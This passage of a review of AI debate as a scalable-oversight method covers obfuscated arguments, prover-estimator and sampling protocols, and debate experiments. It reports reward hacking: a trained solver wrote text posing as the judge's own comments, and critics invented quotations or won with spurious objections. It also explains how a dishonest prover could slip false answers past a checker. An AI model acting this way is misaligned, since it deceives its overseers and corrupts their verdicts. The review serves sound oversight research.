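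In a comment on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, said she was impressed that Brown-Cohen and Irving had found a formal setting in which they could prove meaningful things. But on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions into parts, she wrote, "I don't think this should be a substantial update". She also found the title about avoiding obfuscation a little misleading and expected it to change. The 2026 revision keeps the title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

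Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch for debate, asked her why. Perhaps she already knew that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, the ability to defend a true claim. In that case, he thought, most other people who knew of the problem should change their views significantly. Another possible reason was that the proof shows only that a small estimator exists, a result that might be too weak to matter in practice.

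Barnes confirmed the first point. She had always seen the difficulty as telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and she never denied this in her original post. She added that the new protocol does not solve the examples in that post.

The honest debater's argument about RSA-2048 shows what she means. Suppose the proof that his primality test works has 1,024 steps, and he splits it in half ten times. Both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2 at every level, which sounds very stable. But with ten levels his guaranteed payoff is 1/2^11, or 1 in 2,048. A judge who checked one step at random would catch a single false step once in 1,024 times, so the protocol gives the judge no advantage over checking the whole proof. Barnes made this point in answer to another reader. In her view stability and compactness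 trade off against each other, and the important thing is how fast the judge gains evidence about who is lying as the debate moves through the argument.

Barnes would like a protocol that accepts a long, delicate argument if the debaters would know where to look for a flaw, as in this proof, and rejects it if they would not, as in the list of ranges without a factor. Prover–estimator debate treats both arguments alike.

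Her other hope is that obfuscation may turn out to be rare, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because most of what a system knows has a short and stable justification. She doubts that such a justification always exists. Christiano's counterexample is a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing translated texts. It may know what a sentence means but have no argument for it that people could follow. Such cases could be uncommon, though. She also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

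Irving agreed with her. He thought later experiments on overseeing AI systems had been too weak to detect the problem, and he wanted new ones with human participants and questions chosen to provoke it. Pfau suggested a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge cannot see, and they argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater may offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

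Barnes, Irving and Pfau agree about the mathematics. The protocol is an advance against a dishonest prover, at least on paper, because the honest opponent of an obfuscated argument previously had no good move. For an honest prover with a long chain of necessary steps, it offers nothing beyond what Barnes and Christiano had in 2020. They concluded then that a judge could trust only arguments that are small or robust, and stability quantifies what they called robustness.

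### Judges with a bias, and single questions

Charlie Steiner, another reader, thought Bob would lose if judges had a systematic bias, such as always rating gloomy claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can lead the debate to one that is gloomy but true. If Bob gives the correct probability, the judge in the last round disagrees with him. If he predicts the judge's verdict instead, his probabilities may contradict his earlier ones, which helps Alice.

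Irving answered that debate is a fast way to evaluate a very large computation made up of human judgements. If those judgements are so biased that the full computation would go wrong, evaluating it faster cannot fix that, although other protocols might withstand some kinds of error. He worried particularly about using such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

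The guarantees also ensure only that honesty earns a higher payoff on average over many questions, not that the judge will reach the right verdict on any particular one. The error term η determines how much dishonesty can go unpunished. In the example with 10^19 gates, η is a tenth of the honest payoff, so the theorem does not ensure that Alice loses anything by answering up to one question in ten incorrectly. Reducing this to one in a hundred requires an η ten times smaller, which makes the bound on the estimator's size a hundred times larger. The wrong answers could be the ones about hidden debts or unsafe bridges, and a good average would not make up for them.

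In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that some average-case analysis was necessary, and they left proving this as an open question. By October, four of the six had helped design a protocol that does without average-case analysis. Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen kept the same stability requirement, but their Bob samples the subclaims instead of giving probabilities.

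## Checking by sampling: how much the honest side can leave uncomputed

Prover–estimator debate needs a critic who gives good probabilities, and nobody knows whether training can produce one. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 requires less of the critic. Bob works out how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims, then picks one subclaim at random. He doesn't have to find the false subclaim or estimate how likely each one is to be false.

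### The rules

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a statistical assumption support it. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits her current claim into subclaims, here one for each paper, and answers all of them. If her answers do not imply what she said about the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob checks how easily a few wrong answers could overturn her conclusion. If the argument is more fragile than a limit ρ that the protocol sets in advance, she loses.
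3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most. Alice must defend her answer to it in the next round.

After the last round, a person answers the one remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's. She has to commit to all 99 answers before Bob draws, so she cannot choose which ones to get wrong based on his draw.

Bob measures fragility by fractional block sensitivity, which also measures stability in prover–estimator debate. His way of calculating it also gives him the probabilities for his draw. A set of answers is sensitive if changing all of them, and no others, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition, and he finds it by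 solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. He then draws each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight in the solution divided by the total.

If all 99 subclaims have to be true, each answer is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 99. If the conclusion needs only a majority and Alice says that 50 papers support it, one error among those 50 would overturn it. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 1, and the other 49 get a weight of 0, because a false "no" could not have helped her. If she says that 66 papers support it, at least 17 of those answers have to be wrong to remove the majority, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

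| What the conclusion needs | Alice's answers | Fractional block sensitivity | Least chance of catching a lie, one level | Three such levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims | 99 true | 99 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |
| A majority | 50 true | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| A majority | 66 true | 3.9 | 1 in 3.9 | 1 in 59 |

With a limit of 4, Bob rejects the first two arguments without looking at a single paper.

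### Why a liar gets caught

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and her argument has passed both checks. Her answers to the subclaims imply that false answer, but correct answers would imply the true one, so correcting all the wrong ones would reverse her conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive set, whose total weight is at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

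Alice then has to defend a false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance that a person finds her defending a false answer is at least (1/ρ)^d. This proof does not depend on what Bob knows or on how much computing power Alice has.

To continue the example, suppose each paper's soundness depends on 99 narrower claims, and each of those on 99 questions that a person can answer. The whole argument then rests on 99³ = 970,299 questions. With a limit of 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false verdict in each debate, and each debate takes one human answer. In 293 debates, he would catch it with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

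In the model, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves that she lied. But real people make mistakes. If the person at the end gets 2 in 100 answers wrong, an honest Alice loses about 6 of those 293 debates and the luckiest liar loses about 10. The judge would need several times as many debates to tell them apart.

The inventor whose wheel seemed to speed itself up gave 12 figures that all had to be right. His argument therefore had a sensitivity of 12, and Bob can reject it without saying anything about the figures. An argument that needs every step can pass only if each claim splits into at most four parts. Three levels of splitting then produce at most 64 questions, which a judge could check one by one.

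### What each side must know

An honest Alice always wins if she can find a stable way to split each claim and can answer the subclaims. By the theorem, her time is about d × (T_D + qT), where T_D is the time she needs to split a claim, q is the number of subclaims and T is the time she needs to answer one. In the example she makes three splits and gives 297 answers, instead of 970,299.

This saving depends on T. If Alice has learned to tell at a glance whether a paper is sound, her 297 answers take little work. If she has to work through the 9,801 questions beneath each paper, her first 99 answers alone require working through all 970,299 questions. The honest prover can leave most of the argument unwritten, but she must already know how it would come out. Li and colleagues call their condition solvability, and it plays the same role as the provability condition in prover–estimator debate.

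In prover–estimator debate, the critic had to know whatever the prover knew. Here Bob doesn't need to know what Alice knows. She doesn't choose where the debate goes, so it makes no difference whether she knows where the flaw is. Bob does have to solve the linear program, which has one constraint for every sensitive set. An irregular rule for combining 99 subclaims could have more sensitive sets than any computer could list. For a simple vote, he can find the weights by hand, as above.

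The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover–estimator debate, which held on average over a range of questions and for a Bob who had adapted to one particular Alice. This one holds for each question separately, and the same Bob works against every Alice. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. An honest Alice wins every debate against any Bob, and an Alice who gives a false verdict loses at least one debate in 64.

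This holds only where the truth has a stable argument. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If Alice reports them truthfully, she fails Bob's check and loses every time. If she claims 66, she passes. Sixteen of her answers are then false, so Bob draws one of them with probability 16/66, and if the lower levels favor her, she may lose only about one debate in 62. Her verdict is still correct, since most of the papers do support the assumption, so the theorem about false verdicts does not protect the judge from her false account of the evidence. Training a system this way on closely balanced questions, with one debate per question, could teach it to exaggerate.

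### Why no better checker exists

Li and colleagues also prove that no checker can do much better as long as human judgement is a black box. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the complete tree of subclaims and can talk to Alice without limit, and they count only its questions to the human-judgement oracle.

Suppose every claim in a tree of d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any checker that asks at most m questions, there is a second set of human answers that reverses the verdict but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. However the checker spreads its questions over the bottom of the tree, it will rarely check some set of answers that could reverse the verdict, so it will usually miss a difference confined to that set. The proof requires the questions at the bottom to be distinct, because if they were all the same, the checker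 could learn every answer by asking once.

A checker that is right 99 per cent of the time therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d answers. That is 63 answers when ρ is 4 and d is 3, and about 951,000 for a three-level argument in which all 970,299 answers must be right.

The bound limits how much Bob and the judge together can leave uncomputed. It counts Bob's own oracle queries, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where a person answers only one question. In that protocol, Bob has already predicted every other human answer himself, and each prediction counts as a query.

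Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the barrier. Bob might somehow exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, using the fact that he can solve the same problems she can. Or a protocol might use the inner workings of the oracle, as the most famous theorems about single-prover proofs use the inner workings of a computation. They think the second approach is implausible when the oracle is human judgement, because a checker would in effect have to read the code that produces the judgement.

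### Checking a single AI

Three months before Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues asked whether oversight needs a second debater. They object that debate assumes two AI systems with the same abilities and proper incentives to debate, one of which is truthful. They worry most about the last assumption, which rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim may be true in some settings and false in others.

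The objection applies to some protocols more than others. Doubly-efficient debate works even against a much stronger liar, but prover–estimator debate needs debaters of similar strength. All of them need someone who wants to expose the lie and is able to. Two copies of one model may share a blind spot, and then neither will object. This is less of a problem for the sampling protocol, because Bob follows a fixed procedure. If the rule for combining subclaims is explicit, an ordinary program could solve the linear program and draw the sample, but for an argument in plain English, someone still has to work out which claims depend on which.

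Chen and colleagues have a single prover convince the judge. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the search for a hidden debt, with its 50,000 human judgements, keeps its verdict unless more than 1 per cent of them are wrong. Their simplest protocol for such a case works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole search, lists every question with its answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. He can later reveal any entry and prove that it was on the list, but he cannot change it.
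2. He gives a short cryptographic proof that he knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the instructions lead from those answers to his verdict. The judge does not read the list.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, here 200. The prover reveals them, and people check the answers.

If the verdict is false, more than 500 answers on the list must be wrong. Two hundred random draws then miss all of them about 13 per cent of the time, and 459 draws about 1 per cent of the time. With 50 million judgements, 200 draws would have the same chance of missing every error if the same share were wrong.

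The fingerprint stops only a prover with limited computing power. A prover who could break it could change his answers after seeing which ones the judge had picked. Relying on that limit is uncomfortable when the prover is an AI system, because such systems have begun to find weaknesses in the cryptography people use. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against a prover with unlimited power. These also need roughly 1/ε human answers, or more if later questions depend on earlier answers, but they take more rounds and more work from the judge.

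The single prover has to compute far more than Li and colleagues' Alice. For the argument about 99 papers with 66 in favour at every level, he must produce all 970,299 answers, while she gives 297. The judge also samples less efficiently than Bob. A liar needs at least 17³ = 4,913 false answers, so a uniform draw from the whole list finds one about once in 197 tries. Bob's weighted draw finds one about once in 59 tries because it ignores the papers that Alice counts against her own claim.

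Some oracles need only one check, even for a fragile computation. Suppose the true answers all lie on a straight line and the prover commits to a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so a judge who tests one random point out of a billion will almost certainly expose him. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to polynomials of limited degree, since the curves of two different ones can cross only a limited number of times. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes his questions and another that encodes the answers, and the judge compares them with the oracle at a random point.

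This requires the oracle to answer at every point, including points that correspond to no real question. A standard method extends any database to cover these extra points, but no method can do the same for a person's judgement, because there is no sensible answer to a question halfway between "Is this study flawed?" and "Does clause 14 bind the tenant?"

### Fragile computations

With a single prover, robustness or structure of this kind is unavoidable. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove that for some computations that consult a random oracle, whose answers follow no exploitable pattern, the judge must ask roughly as many questions as the computation has steps. Neither letting her question the prover over many rounds nor assuming that a cheat has limited computing power helps.

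Suppose the result of a computation depends on the answer to each of a million questions. A dishonest prover can change one answer and do everything else correctly. His record is then consistent, and the judge can expose him only by asking that question. If she picks 1,000 questions at random, she has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

A second debater avoids this problem because he has all the answers himself and can identify the wrong one. Chen and colleagues are right that an honest, capable second debater is a strong assumption. But if the computation is fragile and the oracle has no structure, a judge without one has to do his work herself.

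In November, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) gave another solution in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*. They had in mind an AI system that works for a long time and consults databases, services and people as it goes, so their prover keeps a short proof and updates it after every step. Before a robust computation starts, the judge chooses the positions she will check and keeps them secret. She again needs a number of oracle answers proportional to 1/ε.

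It matters that the choice of which answers to check is secret. Suppose a computation asks many questions and returns the majority answer, and a fixed public procedure checks a few of the answers. If those few are "yes" and all the others are "no", the procedure gets the same results as if every answer were "yes", so it accepts the false claim that the majority is "yes". The claim is robustly false, since almost half the answers would have to change to make it true. Goldwasser and Kalai use this example to prove that a public checker that makes no random choices needs either many oracle queries or a long set of public parameters.

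Their other solution works for fragile computations too. The source of each answer adds a digital signature that anyone can check and nobody else can forge. The prover can then show that he used the source's real answers, so the judge need not consult the source.

A signed answer is hard evidence in the economists' sense, because the prover can show it only if the source gave it. The answer may still be wrong. The source also has to supply every answer the computation needs. A database can sign 50,000 records in moments, but 50,000 signed human judgements would take people the same 800 hours as doing the review.

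### Which real arguments are robust?

Since a mathematical proof needs every step, its sensitivity equals the number of steps. A second, independent proof does not help. A liar can overturn the theorem by putting one false step anywhere in each proof, so the sensitivity is still the number of steps in the shorter proof. Sampling is therefore nearly useless for proofs. Mathematicians can manage without it when a computer checks the proof, because checking every step then takes only machine time.

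A claim that needs every part to hold is much easier to dispute than to defend. The argument that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are sound has a sensitivity of 1,000, while the argument that the contract is defective because of clause 14 has a sensitivity of 1, since Bob only needs to check that clause. "8,051 is composite because 83 divides it" is equally easy to check.

A verdict that rests on clause 14 alone is not robust by Chen and colleagues' measure, because changing one answer changes the verdict. A uniform sample would probably miss the clause. With Bob's weights, a judge can check arguments that rest on one decisive point as well as those that rest on a broad majority. Neither method works for long chains of necessary steps.

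Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments in empirical science and law to be stable, because they combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. The example with 66 papers out of 99 fits this. But a paper may count as sound only if it passes all of ten checks, such as whether the researchers randomised properly and reported all their outcomes. The sensitivities of the two levels multiply, so Bob catches a lie about once in 39 debates instead of once in four. Some legal arguments have a similar form. A negligence claim requires a duty, a breach, causation and damage, so its top level has a sensitivity of 4 even before counting the evidence for each element.

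The balance of the evidence affects sensitivity as much as the field does. For two reviews of 99 papers on the same subject, the sensitivity is 3.9 if 66 papers are in favour and 50 if 50 are. People are more likely to want help with the second review, because a quick look at the literature would probably answer the first.

Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects a conclusion against accidental mistakes. But when the conclusion depends on every judgement, redundancy helps a prover who chooses which answers to falsify, just as majority votes helped the dishonest estimator. He needs to falsify a smaller share of the answers than without redundancy, so a random check is less likely to catch him.

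Nobody has measured how many of the questions people want to ask AI systems have robust answers. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked in 2025 when debaters can find independent evidence in practice, and Chen and colleagues still list the robustness of realistic oversight tasks among their open questions. They also list an open question that sampling does not address. Their judge has instructions for the task and lacks only the time to carry them out, but nobody has written instructions for much of the work that people want from AI.

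## Experiments with debaters who hold a hidden text and debaters who must solve the problem

The theorems about debate cover only debaters who meet certain assumptions. Since 2018 researchers have also staged debates, with people or AI systems in each role, and counted how often the judge reaches the right answer. In some of these experiments the debaters have read a text that the judge cannot see, which puts them in much the same position as Grossman's seller, who has counted the apples in the box. In others everyone sees the same question, and the debaters have to work out the answer, with greater skill at doing so as their only advantage over the judge.

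### Debaters who have read the story

Irving and colleagues included a small hidden-evidence experiment in their 2018 proposal. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs that saw the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels. With six pixels from a debate, the judge named the right digit 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent with six random pixels. Irving and colleagues did not test the judge on six pixels chosen by one program alone, so their figures don't show how much the opponent contributed.

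Most later experiments with hidden texts use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories, many of them science fiction. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, so the text was only partly hidden. The judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

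The result might have arisen because the two writers never replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judge and recruited more skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and lost 0.05 of a point for every extra round. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a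 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultancies, in which they questioned a lone expert. They saw only 3.5 per cent of the story in an average debate. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have been right about 92.5 per cent of the time, because some of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. A judge who declared the odds even and stopped at once scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so judges in the consultancies did worse on average than if they had declared even odds at the start.

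When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were about as accurate with debate (78 per cent) as with consultancy (80 per cent). GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. Judges got 87 per cent of consultancies right when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it defended the correct one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. Any method of oversight can look good in an experiment where the liar is incompetent, and most AI debaters have been trained in ways that make them reluctant to lie.

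Each human debater had the whole story, about 28,000 characters, and only had to read it to learn the facts. Michael and colleagues compare their debates with litigation, where each lawyer tries to win by any permitted means. But both debaters had the same information, as the owner and the insurer did in the dispute over the fire, so the experiment doesn't test Shin's cases, in which one party is better informed than the other. A debater who has the text still has to find the right sentence in it. In 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

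Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters on the same collection of stories. Among judges who had not read the story, debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent for weaker language models and from 60 to 88 per cent for people. Many of the stories are in the public domain and may have been in the models' training data, but the model judges' unaided score of 48 per cent on questions with two options suggests that they had retained little useful information from them. The judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

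Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters against copies of themselves, which raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a consultant arguing alone to be more convincing did not produce a similar gain.

### With and without the article

An experimenter who hides a text from the judge can close the gap between judge and debaters by handing over the text, but can't hand over the ability to do mathematics. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with the same models. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters on nine tasks. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same question. The ninth used images that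 everyone could see.

The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same question for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Better | Worse |

In 2024, success with a hidden text did not predict success with a shared question. Debate helped three of the four judges when only the debaters could see the article, but it helped only one when the judges had the same information as the debaters and were merely less skilled. Every judge also did better reading the hidden article itself than judging a debate about it. Khan and colleagues had also tried a few tasks without hidden texts and found that debate did no better than direct answers, though the judge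 in those tasks was the same model as the debaters.

One likely reason is that a program confirmed that each quotation appeared in the article. The debaters therefore had hard evidence in the economists' sense, which a judge who knew nothing about the story could rely on. When debaters argue about a mathematical step, the judge has to check the step itself. A judge that can do this well may not need the debaters, and to one that can't, an honest argument looks much like a dishonest one. This explanation also fits the finding that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate when the article was hidden from it, but made little difference when the judge and debaters saw the same question.

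Debate beat consultancy on every task, with or without an article, when a coin decided which side the consultant defended. That form of consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who believes everything the consultant says is right half the time. Real AI systems usually argue for the answer they think is correct. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its side, it picked the right answer to 84 per cent of the shared questions, so a judge who always believed it would have scored the same. With this consultant, judges did better than they did with debate on the hidden articles. On the shared questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

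Debate still had one advantage. When the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges caught the mistake far more often if an opponent had argued against it. A developer who trains a model on the judge's verdicts may care about this more than about average accuracy, because every wrong answer the judge approves trains the model to produce more like it.

### One critic and a judge who checks

The 2024 judges are now old models, and later experiments on shared questions have given clearer results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses hard programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer argues for the same solution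 without a critic, so no model has to defend a randomly assigned answer.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does not score well when most solutions are right.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Problems the debaters' model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
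|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

The two smallest figures in the last column are indistinguishable from zero. Part of the first gain came from the wording of the judge's instructions, since the gain shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified them.

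The debaters' model was a better solver than the judge in all five pairs, so this advantage cannot explain why only three judges gained. Every debater model was also better at checking solutions than at finding them, which is what debate theorists hope for. But a judge can check solutions too, and it gained only where the critic was better at checking than the judge was and the judge then tested the critic's objection for itself. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in at least two thirds of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in less than a third, because it began to summarise the critic's opinion. Five pairs are few, and Elasky and colleagues call this condition for gains a hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports the same pattern in mathematics.

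Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing. That makes sense for these tasks, because a wrong program fails on some particular input and a wrong rule for a puzzle contradicts one of the examples. A good critic can name a single thing for the judge to check, much as the advocate for "composite" names 83, so the judge doesn't need a longer debate. But the results are therefore weak evidence about the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which a flaw exists and nobody can find it. Elasky and colleagues say that the analysis of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol.

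### Facts that the debaters remember

AI debaters may also know things the judge does not, without having a text to quote. Lechner and colleagues expect this to be AI's main advantage over people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. A judge with that belief had to say whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

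Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments, with about a hundred in each. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while talking to a single consultant left them at about 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing between two options. The margin of error in each experiment is roughly ten points, so debate clearly corrected some people's mistakes, but it is less clear that it made them more accurate than guessing. Groups of judges whose votes were weighted by confidence reached 65.3 per cent.

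Debate helped some model judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters could teach them little but could still mislead them.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for five types of judge, some human and some AI, and found debate better for all of them. The highest accuracy, 78.5 per cent, came from AI judges that imitated particular people, when the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating.

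### Training on the judge's verdicts

All these results come from debaters who were not trained to beat the judge. Once a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the model will find whatever mistakes the judge makes and produce more of the answers that exploit them, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheap substitute for training. For each problem, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer wrote ten solutions and submitted the one the judge liked best. On programming problems, this selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. When the judge also saw a critique, the share of correct solutions rose instead.

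The researchers measured no further gain from a critic that tries as hard as possible to win, although debate theory predicts one. An ordinary critique worked about as well as the one that did the proposer the most damage. They used 28 problems, too few to detect a small effect, and they suspect that the problems were too easy or the proposer too weak for a determined critic to matter. They also checked whether debate helped only by giving the model more time to think. Debate beat extra thinking on programming problems and logic puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs.

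Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward. The judge was a weaker model that never saw the correct answers and did not change during training. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

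Without a critic, the solver learned to write passages that posed as the judge's own comments. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly every solution contained one, and the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic this did not happen. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 for the baseline and 77.3 for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed a little less than half the gap between them. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the gain itself because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when a model has started to get worse, and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

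The judge in this experiment could solve two thirds of the problems on its own. To see whether debate would help a judge that couldn't solve them, Kenton and colleagues switched off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was easier to fool, but when the solver could answer the critique, accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. This result is some of the best evidence so far that debate can help a judge that can't find the answer itself.

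The critics' behaviour was less encouraging. They found real gaps in solutions, but they also quibbled over the wording of the problem, and against the weakened judge they invented quotations. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long answers, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will teach models to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They mention concurrent work on easier problems in which the solver improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

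### Critics who cannot show what is wrong

Arcadia Alignment's researchers turned off the debaters' reasoning to save money, which left the critic with too little computation to search for a flaw before it spoke. The critic often named a supposed flaw, realised it was not one, and tried another. By the time it found a real mistake, the judge no longer believed the critic. An honest debater who has to compute can therefore lose even when it is able to find the flaw.

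Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained to recognize wrong solutions could still have trouble convincing the judge. They trained the critic on a fixed set of solutions, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately, but it improved only slowly when its task was to bring the judge to the correct verdict. An advocate who relies on the Fermat test can be in a similar position, sure that a number is composite but unable to name a factor. In their experiment, though, Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was at fault, because it resisted changing its verdict or gave inconsistent ones. The critic's task was also harder because they marked solutions only by the final answer, so exposing a faulty step did not prove a solution wrong.

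Prover–estimator debate should suit a critic of this kind, since the critic only has to give probabilities. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models of one to eight billion parameters to debate this way about the QuALITY stories, which both sides could read. Stronger models judged the final subclaims. Training had almost no effect. The smallest estimator stayed right about 60 per cent of the time, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle, and the estimator gave each one a probability of about one half.

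Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and do not regard it as a refutation of the protocol. Their evidence for a general mismatch is thin because the models were small and the debates were shallow. The estimator also learned from the stronger models' verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the theory it loses whatever the prover gains. And if a prover cannot split a claim sensibly, the experiment does not test whether the protocol rewards honest splitting.

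None of these experiments limited the honest debater to a fixed amount of computing while giving the dishonest debater more, which is the situation doubly-efficient debate is meant to handle. Guan and Hou also did not build arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. That test comes last in their plan for further work, after the models have learned to split claims coherently and give sensible probabilities.
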